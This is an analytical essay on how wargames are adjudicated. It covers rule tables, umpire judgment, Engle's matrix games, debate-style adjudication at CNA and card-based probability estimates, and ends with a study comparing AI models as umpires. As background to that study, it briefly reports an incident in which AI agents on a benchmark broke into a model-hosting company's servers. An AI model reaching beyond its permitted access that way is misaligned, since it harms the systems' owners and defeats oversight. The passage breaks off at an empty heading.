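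The umpires follow each attack through a chain of steps, from finding the target to fixing its position, tracking it, aiming, firing and assessing the damage. Even an excellent missile can therefore fail because the attacker lost track of the ship. Suppose a table gives the missile a 70 per cent chance of hitting a ship that the attacker is tracking. If the umpires think the attacker's sensors have a 90 per cent chance of keeping track despite jamming, the overall chance of a hit is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. If they put the chance of keeping track at 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 21 per cent. The table covers what testers can measure, but the difference between these results comes from the umpires' judgment of the jamming. Koerner said that the effects of reconnaissance, and of attempts to block it, remain difficult to assess.

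Halsey Alfa plays two or three basic scenarios repeatedly, looking for tactics that keep succeeding or failing. One odd ruling therefore matters less than in a single large game, where it can decide the outcome. The games are not fully independent, though, because they share tables. If a tactic keeps failing, replaying the scenario with different table values would help show whether the tactic is poor or a value is wrong.

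The US Army's Futures Command tests ideas about future forces with the Operational Wargaming System, which it adopted from the Marine Corps. Lieutenant Colonel Tom Flounders described its adjudication to the forum as semi-rigid and open. The rules provide a baseline, and experts advise on new technology and the enemy's intentions and capabilities. Blue and Red each have a facilitator who knows the rules. Other staff turn the players' whiteboard plans into orders in Vassal, an open-source program for playing board wargames on a computer. Players can therefore concentrate on using their forces without first mastering a dense rulebook.

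A turn has ten steps and takes about six hours:

1. planning
2. naval movement
3. air movement
4. information and cyber operations
5. reconnaissance and special forces
6. air combat
7. long-range strikes and naval combat
8. ground movement and combat
9. resupply and rebuilding of forces
10. assessment

The ground step takes the most time. Before play, the staff decide how future weapons and terrain should change the rules, so they make many of the difficult judgments before they know which side will benefit. During play, the participants see causes and effects as they happen, whereas players at the Naval War College wait for a report. However, play is slower. Flounders said that more turns produce more data, but detailed rules make each turn longer.

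Semi-rigid adjudication lets umpires overrule the rules, but it still needs some limit on when they may do so. If they overrule every result that surprises them, they are running a free game with extra calculations. A written record helps more here than in a purely free game, because it can show both the result the rules gave and the umpire's replacement. An analyst can then count the changes, see whether they favoured one side and ask what would have happened without them. This would provide much of the information about umpires that Downes-Martin wants, with little extra work.

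Sometimes umpires have no table to start from and must build a rule from judgment. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory described a game about small units trying to survive within reach of enemy weapons. Blue could hide, deceive Red or disrupt Red's picture of the battlefield, and no existing model covered the effects. The game team created a "Q-score" for how well Red understood what it was seeing. Red had to describe what it was attacking and exactly where it was aiming, and the umpires used the score to evaluate each target separately. The scale still rested on the team's judgment, but it gave the umpires one standard for every attack.

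## Matrix games, where players argue for their moves

In a matrix game, a move's chance of success is based on the players' arguments, so the game needs neither a table of effects nor an umpire with long experience of the problem. According to ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games*, Chris Engle, an American clinical social worker, devised the method because he wanted a wargame based on words rather than numbers.

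Engle invented matrix games in 1988, although some sources date them to 1992. Bob Cordery, who later edited *The Nugget*, the magazine of the British hobby group Wargame Developments, recalls on his blog, Wargaming Miscellany, that it printed Engle's first article on the idea in May 1988. A second article in July already used the name "matrix game". Engle, in *Free Engle Matrix Games*, also dates the invention to 1988 and describes his 1992 rules as the fullest version of the original game. University XP's *What are Matrix Games* (2025) gives 1992 for the invention, and the Wargame Developments handbook (2019) gives the same year for publication. Engle published booklets of rules and scenarios in 1992, which probably explains the later date.

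### What "matrix" meant

Engle wanted a player to be able to play a whole country. Other designers gave a number to everything they thought relevant and let the numbers interact, which Engle thought missed a nation's culture, beliefs and self-image. Wargame Developments describes how he started from Kant's philosophy and drew up a "matrix" of words, such as ambush, fear, supply lines and rout, to prompt players' arguments. He took from Hegel the idea that argument and counter-argument lead to a synthesis.

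Early games had these words on 54 cue cards. When Cordery helped run a game about the Peninsular War in 1991, he found that players no longer needed the cards after a couple of turns. The word "matrix" then took on wider meanings. Engle's website uses it for the scenario, including the maps, the characters and the problem the players must solve. In *What are Social Matrix Games* (2025), Engle uses it for each player's mental picture of the situation, in which every piece of information is a cell. He adds that no two players are likely to have the same picture, which is one reason they have something to argue about.

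### One turn

In the original form of the matrix game, a player states an action, its result and up to three reasons. Wargame Developments gives the example of a commander who force-marches an army to Madrid. The stated result is that the army arrives, because the weather is fair, the troops have rested and the commander knows the route. If it were February and the army had just fought a hard battle, an umpire would doubt at least two of those reasons. Cordery remembers a newcomer whose first argument, "I win!", failed because he could not think of three reasons for it.

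Mouat (2020), in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games*, recommends a version in which the other players answer with reasons the action might fail. Each side gets one action a turn, so players have to show what they consider most urgent. Mobilising a militia and ordering a missile strike would take two turns. The action must also have a measurable effect, so a press statement counts only if the player claims it will, for example, raise the government's approval rating.

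A facilitator acts as umpire and stops players from repeating a point in new words. The facilitator may count one compelling reason as two, or several weak reasons as one. Players sometimes object to an action's consequences instead of questioning whether the action would work. Mouat treats that as a concession that the action will succeed, and moves the discussion on to how good the result will be.

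If nobody objects, the action succeeds without a roll. This keeps the game moving and saves the dice for actions that somebody doubts, which is a better reason for the rule than the one Mouat gives. Mouat argues that players have chosen what they most want to happen that turn, so it should happen unless something is wrong with it. This argument is weak because leaders often badly want things that are unlikely.

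In Mouat's version, players can object without using up their argument for the turn, but this was not always so in earlier games. Cordery describes a game about the siege of Khartoum in which a player on the Sudanese side argued that a failed Irish Home Rule Bill had brought down the British government, and that the new one had ordered its troops to leave Sudan. The British players defeated this with counter-arguments, but these used up their arguments for the turn, so they made no progress towards relieving the city. An ambitious argument could therefore help its side even when it failed.

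Players may argue about almost anything, including the weather, public opinion and each other's troops. A player cannot order an opponent's soldiers to retreat, but can argue that their morale is low because they have not been paid for months. The main exception is another player's decision. If someone is playing the prime minister, there is no point in arguing that the prime minister accepts a treaty, because the other players can ask that person. Mouat leaves time between turns for such negotiations.

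The facilitator records each result on a map or flip chart, and it stands as fact until another argument changes it. A player may later argue that the rebels lose the city, but not that they never took it. At the end of the turn, the facilitator adds consequences that nobody argued for, such as refugees leaving a city where there is fighting. Mouat recommends at least six turns of no more than 30 minutes each, so that players have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions.

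The choice of sides affects the results before anyone argues. In a Baltic crisis game with separate players for Russia, the United States, Poland, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states, Russia would get one action a turn and the others would get seven between them. Mouat would combine some of the smaller states and perhaps add a group of Russian dissidents. This makes for a better contest, but it also means the designer has decided how much each side can do in a month, much as the designer of a rigid game does by setting movement rates.

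### Who decides whether an argument succeeds

The umpire can rate the strength of the argument. The blog Tin Man Matrix Games gives examples from the years around the start of the Second World War. A German player argues for annexing Austria because it has a large Nazi party and hardly any army, and because the Western powers cannot intervene. The umpire would probably rate this "very strong". An Italian plan to conquer Greece in five weeks rates as weak or moderate because it has only two supporting reasons, an army in Albania and poor Greek morale.

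An umpire can draw on research that the players have not read, but Mouat warns that the game may seem scripted if players attribute its results to the umpire instead of their own decisions. For technical questions, such as whether a type of hacking attack is possible, he would ask a panel of experts, as long as they explain their reasons.

The players can also talk until they agree on what happens, but this is slow and they may never agree. Mouat finds it easier to get agreement on the chance of success and then roll for the result.

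Mouat suggests a vote when senior officers refuse to use dice. In a show of hands, everyone should vote at once if possible, with the most senior people last so that they don't influence their subordinates. He also offers cards for "agree", "disagree" and "I'm not sure". A narrow majority with many unsure votes suggests that the action has little effect and that few people care. A narrow majority with hardly any unsure votes means that the action is divisive and may provoke a backlash.

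Deciding actions by vote removes chance from the result, which hides uncertainty and can make a risky series of moves look safe. If ten people all think an action has a 60 per cent chance of success, all ten may vote for it, and it succeeds for certain. Three such actions in a row would all succeed by vote, but with dice all three would succeed only about 22 per cent of the time.

In Engle's online version, any player may challenge a move, and the move must survive a 50/50 roll for each challenge. If three players challenge it, its chance falls to one in eight. Engle accepts that moves which bother many people will usually fail. The rule is simple, but it makes a move's success depend more on how many players dislike it than on how plausible it is.

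### Two dice and a target of seven

In hobby games, the player usually rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more. Each accepted reason adds one to the roll, and each accepted objection subtracts one. The chance of success is again the share of the 36 possible dice combinations that total 7 or more after these adjustments.

| Reasons minus objections | Roll needed before modifiers | Combinations out of 36 | Chance of success |
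|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 28% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 15 | 42% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 26 | 72% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83% |
| +3 | 4 or more | 33 | 92% |

If the umpire accepts one reason for the February march to Madrid and two objections to it, the army has a 42 per cent chance of arriving. Moving from −1 to 0 adds about 17 percentage points, but moving from +2 to +3 adds only about 8, so a player with two net reasons has little to gain from looking for a third.

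An evenly balanced argument succeeds 58 per cent of the time, a "narrative bias" that Mouat accepts because it helps the story to develop. Facilitators who want exactly 50 per cent can roll one red die and one green die, and rule that a total of 7 fails if the red die is higher. The red die is higher in three of the six combinations that make 7, so this rule reduces the number of successful combinations from 21 to 18 out of 36.

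Opposed rolls can change the odds more than players may realise. Mouat suggests that both sides roll when forces fight, because it raises the tension. If the attacker needs 6 or more, the defender needs 5 or less, and they roll again until one side succeeds and the other fails. The attacker succeeds while the defender fails in 52 per cent of rounds (0.72 × 0.72), and the reverse happens in 8 per cent (0.28 × 0.28). Since they reroll all other rounds, the attacker wins about 87 per cent of fights, instead of the 72 per cent expected from a single roll.

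### Small steps and accepted facts

Suppose a player plans a coup. If the player tries to seize power in one action, opponents can cite the loyal garrison, the hostile broadcaster and the palace guards. Even counting the player's own good reasons, the balance is −1 and the chance of success is 42 per cent. The player could instead win over the garrison, then take the broadcaster and finally enter the palace. If each step has a balance of +2, its chance of success is 83.3 per cent, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.833³, or 58 per cent.

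Splitting the plan helps because each step gives opponents less to object to, but only if each step is quite likely to succeed. Three steps need a chance of about 75 per cent each to match a single action at 42 per cent. At +1 each, all three would succeed only 38 per cent of the time, and the player would do better to attempt the coup at once.

It also matters whether a player can try again. Under Engle's shortest rules, an action that fails cannot happen later in the game. If the facilitator allows new attempts, the bold player can try once a turn and has about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three turns. Small steps are therefore best when failure is final or very damaging, as a failed coup usually would be for its leader. But they take three turns out of perhaps six, which gives the other sides time to respond.

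Small steps are more attractive when each success becomes an accepted fact that can support the next argument. Mouat gives an automatic bonus to arguments that build on earlier successes. If winning over the garrison starts at +1, taking the broadcaster might then be +2 and entering the palace +3. The chance that all three succeed is 55 per cent (0.72 × 0.83 × 0.92), compared with 38 per cent if the earlier steps gave no help. A player who dislikes the odds of an action can also spend a turn preparing for it, but gives up the chance to respond immediately to an opponent.

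Mouat distinguishes established facts from assumptions. An established fact comes from the players' briefings or an earlier successful argument, and players can use it as a reason straight away. Suppose a player says that a crowd of protesters drives off trained police, but nothing in the game yet makes that likely. The player would first have to argue that the protesters have weapons, greatly outnumber the police or are unusually devoted to their cause. If that argument succeeds, the facilitator can mark the protesters' counter with a +1 for later turns.

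Advantages can also be general. A government that successfully argues for anti-corruption measures may receive a counter for popular support, which it can spend on a later roll. In *ISIS Crisis*, a game about Iraq, every argument that depends on a decision by the Iraqi government starts at −1 because of the government's incompetence. The player can remove the penalty by successfully arguing for reform, but has to do so while other players are dealing with the war.

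A wrong fact can also support later arguments. If the group accepts too easily that the garrison has changed sides, every later step of the coup becomes more likely, even if the group judges those steps carefully. Mouat limits large projects to about three successful arguments, though mainly to stop one project from dominating the game.

### Estimative probability

Mouat used dice with modifiers for years but now recommends estimative probability for policy and analytical games. After the arguments, everyone present, including people without a role in the game, chooses a card showing their estimate of the move's chance of success. They choose without discussion and reveal their cards together. The facilitator combines the estimates into one figure and briefly discusses any extreme estimates. Someone then rolls percentage dice against that figure.

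To combine the cards, Mouat prefers the mode (the most common estimate) or the median (the middle one) to the mean, because they need less arithmetic. The median is the better choice for small groups. Suppose five people choose 30, 30, 70, 90 and 90. The modes are 30 and 90, the median is 70 and the mean is 62. A competitive player could lower the mean to 58 by changing a 30 to a 10, but the median would still be 70.

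The facilitator should also record the spread, because the median alone doesn't show whether the participants agree. Five cards of 70 have the same median as the five above, but the participants who wrote the five above are divided over whether the action will probably work. Disagreement may be a more useful finding than agreement because it shows where the participants understand the problem differently.

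Mouat bases the procedure on the writer James Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd. People need different information and opinions, they must judge independently, they should be able to draw on local knowledge, and there must be a way to combine their judgments. Players choose their figures in secret and reveal them together, which helps with independence, but they have all just heard the same arguments. *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a presentation by the British defence research laboratory Dstl, warns that the cards may reinforce groupthink. Players may also choose low figures to hurt a rival, so Mouat watches the direct competitors of the player whose action is being judged, and sometimes bars players from estimating the chances of their own actions.

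He also cites research by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who found that role-play can predict decisions in conflicts better than experts or game theory can. Their finding supports having people play the leaders in a crisis. It is weaker support for the estimates on the cards, which usually concern whether an action would work, not what people would decide. Mouat says he is continually surprised by the predictive power of matrix games. Engle thinks nobody should use them to make predictions. He writes that if a player says a ball drops, the game shows only what the players think physics would do. Engle's position is safer for judging an action's chance of success, but the choices players make in their roles may still tell an analyst something about a real opponent.

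### Debate-style adjudication at CNA

"Leaving the Matrix Behind", Burns and colleagues' summary of Jeremy Sepinsky's talk at the 2022 forum, describes how matrix games can develop into what he calls debate-style adjudication. CNA runs 10 to 20 wargames a year for the American armed forces and defence leadership. In the debate style, experts argue with their counterparts about what the players' moves would do and compromise on a plausible result. Players explain their intentions and defend their decisions, and everyone can hear why the group reached its result.

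Sepinsky thinks wargames exist mainly to give people a shared story of possible events. He had already argued in *Is It a Wargame?* (2021) that adding detail is not the key to a better wargame.

He recommends debate for small groups and for new subjects, such as future technology, where nobody knows what figures a model would need. Experts may notice connections that no modeller has included. They can also move from a single engagement to national strategy more easily than a model can. Debate can also be useful when there is no time to build a model and a good enough answer will do.

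The method works poorly with large groups. Players may also submit moves at different levels of detail, or fail to make their priorities clear. Sepinsky mostly blames this on players' limited knowledge, and so stresses choosing the right people. He considers reconnaissance one of the hardest problems, and asks how losing a satellite constellation would affect forces in the field. He wants researchers to develop models for such questions.

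This last point weakens his case for using debate on subjects that nobody understands. Experts can agree on what happens when the satellites fail, but their agreement doesn't make the answer reliable. Sepinsky says that confidence should rise with the number of experts and their knowledge, and he compares the result to an article, which readers should trust only as far as they trust its authors. That is sensible when the experts know the subject and bring different information to it. If they all rely on the same guess, adding more experts doesn't make the answer more reliable.

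Mouat and Sepinsky also disagree about how much people should talk. Sepinsky relies on discussion to bring experts to a compromise. Mouat cuts discussion short because he believes too much communication makes a group less intelligent, and he wants separate estimates before anyone compromises. A facilitator could combine the two approaches by collecting secret estimates, asking the people with the highest and lowest figures to explain them, and collecting estimates again. The difference between the two rounds would show how far the discussion had changed people's minds.

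### Taking the argument out

Dstl values matrix games for teaching and for identifying which factors matter in a new problem, but is more doubtful about using them for analysis. Umpires have to judge arguments quickly, often without data, and may treat similar actions differently within the same game. Games also tend to focus on the subjects players know best.

In 2021 Dstl began looking for a more repeatable method, which led to a game named *Contested*. Players choose from a long list of actions, and an outcomes booklet gives the chances of success and the likely effects. Dstl had experts review the figures and tested them in play. It describes the result as "essentially a Matrix Game with rigid adjudication", although the game lacks the main feature of a matrix game, which is arguing over the chance of success. *Contested* has the consistency of other rigid games, but players no longer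 have to explain why an action should work or listen to reasons why it might fail. ShadowBox Training considers that exchange the main way people learn from a matrix game.

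## Which strategies each method favours

Each adjudication method favours a different kind of plan, even when the umpires are fair and the players equally able, because a plan's strengths help only if they affect the ruling. Rigid adjudication favours plans that are strong in factors the rules quantify, such as numbers, range and terrain. Free adjudication favours plans that fit what the umpire expects to work. Matrix games favour plans that players can support with reasons the other participants accept.

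### Three ways to take a river town

In an invented example, a commander must take a town on the far bank of a river. The commander could attack across the bridge with three times the garrison's strength, cross by night at an unguarded ford, or persuade the garrison to yield. Nobody is playing the garrison's commander, so adjudication has to determine how the garrison responds.

The rigid game uses a combat results table and one six-sided die. An attack at 3:1 succeeds on a roll of 3 or more, a 67 per cent chance. A night crossing succeeds only on a 5 or 6, a 33 per cent chance. The designer set that chance for all night crossings, so it is the same whether the ford is guarded or empty. The rules don't cover persuasion, so the commander can't try it.

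In the free game, two umpires give the attack a 60 per cent chance and think the garrison is unlikely to yield, but they disagree about the night crossing. The cautious umpire, who once watched a battalion get lost in the dark, gives the crossing a 30 per cent chance. The confident umpire, who has led several night crossings, gives it 70 per cent.

The matrix game uses the usual two dice and target of 7. The participants accept the commander's advantage in numbers as a reason for the attack and the defended bridge as a reason against it, for a balance of 0. The night crossing has three accepted reasons (an empty ford, a dark night and a local guide) and one objection (units may lose touch). Persuasion has two accepted reasons (the garrison is unpaid and expects no relief) and one objection (the garrison commander's pride).

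| Plan | Rigid | Free, cautious umpire | Free, confident umpire | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at 3:1 | 67% | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| Night crossing | 33% | 30% | 70% | 83% |
| Persuasion | No rule | Unlikely | Unlikely | 72% |

The attack is the best plan in the rigid game and the worst in the matrix game, although its chance of success differs by only nine percentage points between the two games. A sponsor might ask for more battalions after seeing only the rigid game, but for more night training after seeing only the matrix game.

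The matrix result depends partly on how the participants divide up the reasons. A local guide is a small advantage and a 3:1 superiority is a large one, but each adds one to the roll. This favours a plan with several modest advantages over a plan with a single large one. A facilitator could count the superiority as two reasons, but that would raise the attack's chance of success only to 72 per cent, still lower than the night crossing's.

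### How players adapt

After a turn or two, the commander in the rigid game stops looking for fords and gathers troops until the ratio reaches 3:1. The defender has no reason to guard the fords, because guarding them doesn't change the odds, so both sides concentrate at the bridges. An analyst may conclude that modern war favours massed attacks, even though the combat results table produced most of that pattern.

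In the free game, a commander who doesn't know which umpire will rule should treat the night crossing as a 50 per cent chance, the average of the two estimates, and choose the attack. A commander who does know can attack under the cautious umpire and cross by night under the confident one. If each umpire is equally likely to rule, this raises the average chance of success from 60 to 65 per cent. Players who have served with the umpire, or who think as the umpire does, therefore have an advantage. This is acceptable if the umpire is a good judge of war and the game is meant to teach that judgment, but it is a serious fault if the sponsor wants to compare the plans.

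Players in the matrix game look for plans they can support with several separate reasons. The defender also has a good reason to guard the ford, because a guard removes one of the commander's reasons and gives the defender a new objection. This lowers the balance from +2 to 0 and the chance of success from 83 to 58 per cent. Players learn a better lesson on this point from the matrix game than from the rigid one, since real defenders guard fords.

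Some habits appear under any method. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, observes that players are more aggressive than they would be in war, partly because they needn't plan beyond the last move. Blue players in Cold War games often lost amphibious groups because they had left them exposed. Adjudication can encourage or curb this aggression. If the rules reward only capturing a town, a ruinous assault on the last turn makes sense. An umpire can discourage such an assault by asking what forces the commander would have left to hold the town the next day.

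### Luck and the needs of the game

Dice help the weaker side because a lucky run can let it damage a much stronger force. Rubel describes a board game at the US Naval War College in which a small Red force hit its target only on a 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die. Red hit five times in a row, a chance of about three in ten thousand, and badly damaged a much larger Blue fleet. A deterministic table uses no dice, so the weaker side gains nothing by gambling and the best plan is usually to bring more force.

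Rubel accepts dice for events that are random in reality, such as some radar detections, but not as a substitute for everything the designer left out. Most wargames run only once, so a freak result can shape every later decision, which is a fair objection to dice that produce such extremes. But players who use only deterministic tables may also learn a false lesson, that a weaker force never wins.

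An umpire can overrule a freak result, but this may protect a bad plan. In the Japanese wargame before Midway, a lucky roll let American bombers sink a carrier, and the umpires put it back in the game. Historians have often cited this as a sign of overconfidence. Rubel defends the umpires because the aircraft were level bombers, which had generally been ineffective against ships. He may be right about the bombers, but the ruling also helped a plan that the umpires' own navy was about to carry out. An umpire who cared only about protecting that plan would have ruled the same way.

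In free games, umpires sometimes start from the result they need. If a training game requires a battle on the far bank of a river by morning, they can decide that the night crossing succeeded and then work out how. Rubel considers this legitimate, but says that such games can only reveal relationships and flaws in plans, not "who would win". He gives more weight to the outcome of a rigid game if its rules represent war well.

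Control can favour a strategy without changing any combat results. In the College's Global 2000 game, Blue's strategy depended on quick political approval, and it succeeded because control supplied that approval. The game's directors pressed the small group of experts playing the American national leadership to decide quickly, and the experts let Blue's commanders strike first and win a crushing victory. The official report praised fast, networked command, but Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support that conclusion.

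Some sponsors may want a particular strategy to win. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, an American professional body. One of the group's teams listed ways to build a game that would deceive a decision-maker, including designing adjudication to favour a preselected outcome, making supporters of the favoured strategy umpires, and using simulations that nobody could inspect. A sponsor can therefore misuse both rigid and free adjudication.

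### Do good methods agree?

A defender of wargaming could reply that the river-town game is badly adjudicated. A better designer would add a bonus for an unguarded ford, better umpires would compare their experience before ruling, and careful participants would give a local guide less weight than a 3:1 superiority. The designer could even write a rule for surrender, since Rubel thinks some effects on morale are predictable. For example, outflanked units tend to lose cohesion, and generals tend to withdraw when an enemy threatens their main supply route. If the problem is well understood, all three methods can use the same evidence and should give similar answers.

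The reply is plausible for the frontal attack, which armies have made many times. Even in the invented example, the estimates for it range only from 58 to 67 per cent, compared with 30 to 83 per cent for the night crossing. Measuring the differences in real games would require an experiment that changes only the adjudication method.

But armies may understand a problem less well than they think. In an essay in the working group's report, the wargamer John Hanley cites Wayne Hughes, who developed the salvo equations and found that results in structured exercises and real combat differed by factors of three, five, seven or more. A table and an umpire could agree closely about an attack because both relied on the same exercises.

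Adding more rules can also increase a model's error. Hanley estimates this error by multiplying the error of a typical variable by the square root of the number of variables. With 5,000 variables and an error of 10 per cent in each, this gives 0.1 × √5,000, so the answer is accurate only to within a factor of about seven. With 50 variables, the result is about 0.7. This is a rough guide, because some variables matter far more than others. Still, a designer who adds a rule for every kind of ford, guide and garrison may make the table fairer to unusual plans without making its results more accurate.

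Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Hanley proposes having different teams model the same conflict, or one team use several models, and treats agreement as a test of objectivity. He reports that teams using more than one model learned considerably more about the problem. Peter Perla, writing in the same report, warns that similar results in repeated games may be reliable without being valid. The two views are compatible if disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two umpires with the same information put the chance of a successful crossing at 30 and 70 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, but both could still be wrong if they agreed on 50 per cent.

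### What novelty changes

Suppose both armies acquire cheap drones with night cameras. The table's figure for night crossings and the umpires' experience both come from earlier wars. In the matrix game, one player argues that the drones will spot the crossing, and another argues that they will guide the troops safely across. The two arguments get equal weight, though nobody knows which matters more.

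NATO's handbook warns against using tables from industrial-age warfare to adjudicate future digital combat. The Naval War College had a similar problem after the Cold War. Hanley writes that the College's computer models, built for traditional fleet battles, did not suit terrorism or the conflicts in the Balkans and Somalia. As its games turned to these subjects, the College also lost, within about three years, the people who knew how to use the models.

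Hanley's classification of uncertainty, summarised by Rubel, helps show where more evidence would bring the methods' rulings closer together. The depth of the ford on a given night is a statistical question that river records could answer. The result of an assault at 3:1 is also uncertain, but past battles give some idea of the odds. Whether the garrison yields depends on another person's choice, so the sponsor would learn more from adding a player to make that choice than from improving the table.

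The drones create what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy: people don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related, and more data from old battles won't help much. This weakens the reply that good methods converge, and fits Downes-Martin's argument that the usual methods fail on novel problems. The methods may give very different answers, which at least warns the sponsor, or they may agree and give no warning because everyone shares the same outdated assumption.

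A rigid game may have no rule for a new plan, or its rules may class the plan as an old one with poor odds. In a free game, the plan's chances depend heavily on who is umpiring. A new plan often does better in a matrix game, because players can invent reasons for it and nobody has yet seen it fail, although a cautious group may object that nobody has tried it.

Asking for credible rulings can also work against new plans. NATO's only fixed rule about which method to use is that players and the people who receive the results must find it credible. If a new tactic would succeed in a way that none of them expects, a correct ruling may look like a mistake. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise designers to keep play as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions without letting them drive the game. Doing both is hard when the sponsor's preconceptions are wrong.

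### Matching adjudication to purpose

The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory chooses the depth of adjudication based on a game's purpose. Philip Dupree presented its "imperfect taxonomy" at the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues summarise. The taxonomy sorts games by whether designers fix or vary the capability (equipment and forces) and the concept (the idea for using them).

| Purpose | Capability and concept | What players do | Output | Adjudication |
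|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | Both unknown | Discuss | Observations | Illustrative, with plausible results |
| Explore | Both vary | Propose ideas | Hypothesis | Illustrative, with plausible results |
| Research | One fixed, one varies | Play repeatedly | Theory | Comparative, with probable results |
| Test | Both fixed | Decide | Recommendation | Granular, with deterministic results |

*Littoral Maneuver* was a discovery game about how Marines could be useful in coastal waters. Players designed light, medium and heavy craft and tried them against a live opponent. *Ender's Shadow* was an exploration game about what a Marine Littoral Regiment, a unit designed for coastal warfare, could do alone and with other forces. It revealed suitable missions that nobody had considered. To find them, the umpires did not need to know exactly how often each mission would succeed.

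Research games are more demanding because they compare alternatives, so Dupree wants their tables to represent capabilities accurately. That isn't always possible. No existing model covered the effects studied in *Ender's Rise*, the research game for which the team invented its "Q-score". Test games are rare at the Laboratory and have to be small. When a sponsor needs precise figures, the question normally goes to specialists in simulation or experiments.

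Matching the adjudication's level of detail to the game's purpose prevents a common waste of effort, since a discovery game doesn't need a detailed missile table. The adjudication will still favour certain plans, though. Discovery games at the Laboratory normally use debate, so players are likely to discover plans that people can explain well. A research game about boats and bridges will undervalue boats if its table omits unguarded fords, however many times people play it. The designer therefore has to ask both how detailed the adjudication should be and which strengths it leaves out.

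The Marine Corps' *Wargaming Division* page describes the service's past wargaming as largely qualitative, with manual adjudication. The Corps expects the Neller Center, its wargaming facility, to allow rigorous testing and inform spending decisions. Better facilities could make games easier to repeat and record, but they cannot supply missing evidence about untried weapons.

Designers can also combine methods. Turnitsa describes a touch-screen map, in early development at Georgia Tech in 2016, on which a referee could accept, change or ignore the computer's result. This would combine a computer's detail with some of the flexibility of a tabletop game. But if the designer uses a different method for each plan, the plan judged by the most generous method gains an advantage. If the river-town game uses the table for the attack, the cautious umpire for the crossing and argument for the persuasion,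 the three plans have a 67, 30 and 72 per cent chance of success. Persuasion becomes the best plan, partly because matrix dice give even a balanced argument a 58 per cent chance.

### Plausible and predicted results

A result is plausible if it could reasonably happen in the situation, so opposite results can both be plausible. The night crossing might surprise the garrison, or half the force might get lost. A prediction states which result will happen or how likely each one is. A sponsor deciding whether to rely on night crossings in a real war needs a prediction, and umpires whose estimates differ as widely as 30 and 70 per cent can't supply one.

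Rubel thinks wargames can indicate possible causes and effects but can never truly predict. Hanley gives them more credit for prediction. In February 1990 the US Navy's Strategic Studies Group played a game about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. Hanley writes that the game correctly predicted what would drive the Soviet response, and showed that the Navy had too few precision weapons and that moving forces to the region would be a problem.

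Hanley's example shows that a game can identify important factors before a war, but not that the umpires' odds were accurate. He agrees that one play of a game can't predict a specific outcome. He also lists successes without counting the games whose findings proved wrong. A planner could reasonably have used the 1990 game to justify checking the Navy's stock of precision weapons, but not to estimate the chance of winning the war.

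## What changed when only the adjudication method changed

In *Thumb on the scale* (October 2026), Daniel Epstein of Monash University gave different AI umpires the same moves and die rolls. Epstein had found no earlier study that compared adjudication methods while holding everything else fixed.

The moves came from nine games of an exercise run by the Long Game Project, a consultancy that Epstein founded. The scenario was based on a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The seven roles included the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of agents. Each game lasted six turns, each representing a month. The nine games paired each of three standards of evidence about the agents' intentions with each of three sets of die rolls. Each game had 42 actions, for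 a total of 378. Every action came from a script, so no player could react to a ruling.

### One action under two umpires

Each action came with a claimed chance of success and a list of reasons for and against it. The umpire set a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reached the difficulty. Under the rigid method, a rulebook supplied both numbers:

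*difficulty* = (100 − *claimed per cent*) / 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 20

*modifier* = reasons for − reasons against, kept between −3 and +3, plus any adjustment for the player's resources

Under the semi-rigid method, an AI umpire started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them within limits if it gave its reasons. Under the free method, it chose both numbers itself and treated the player's figure as one more claim to weigh. Epstein tried both methods with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A panel of four models (those two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) also ruled on every action. Each member ruled separately under the free method, and the panel's ruling was the median of their odds.

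In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a difficulty of 9 and a modifier of +2, so the total is 12 and the action succeeds. Gemini, ruling freely, sets a difficulty of 12 and no modifier, so the same roll of 10 fails.

Under the rulebook, this action had a 70 per cent chance of success, since any roll of 7 or more would succeed, and Gemini gave it 45 per cent. These odds lead to different outcomes only if the die shows 7 to 11. The other 15 faces give the same outcome under both. Over many rolls, the share of outcomes that change should be close to the average gap between the two umpires' odds. The experiment fits this fairly well. When Gemini replaced Opus under the free method, the odds moved by 20 percentage points on average and 17.5 per cent of outcomes changed.

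### How often an umpire disagreed with itself

Epstein then had the same AI umpires rule again on the same actions and rolls. Repeat disagreement is the share of outcomes that changed.

| Umpire | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

In a game of 42 actions, this amounts to about six changed outcomes under the free method and between one and three under the semi-rigid method. Fewer changes under the semi-rigid method are unsurprising, because an umpire who starts from a fixed number has less room to vary, but the size of the difference is new. The difference was also fairly consistent across games. Opus changed more outcomes under the free method in all nine games, and Gemini did so in six and tied in the other three.

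Copying the rulebook does not seem to fully explain why semi-rigid umpires were steadier. Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty in 92.9 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings and Opus in only 16.4 per cent, yet Opus was the steadier of the two. A starting number may steady an umpire even when the umpire moves away from it, though the experiment does not show why.

Most of the second runs came six weeks after the first, and the companies may have updated their models in between. Such updates probably explain little of the disagreement under the free method. Epstein accidentally started each Opus repeat twice, giving three runs to compare, and any two of the free runs differed on at least 14 per cent of outcomes. The umpires could also see their own earlier rulings in the same game, so one changed ruling may have influenced later ones. These percentages are therefore what someone using the models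 at their default settings might get, and a more tightly controlled set-up might produce more consistent rulings.

### What chance alone would produce

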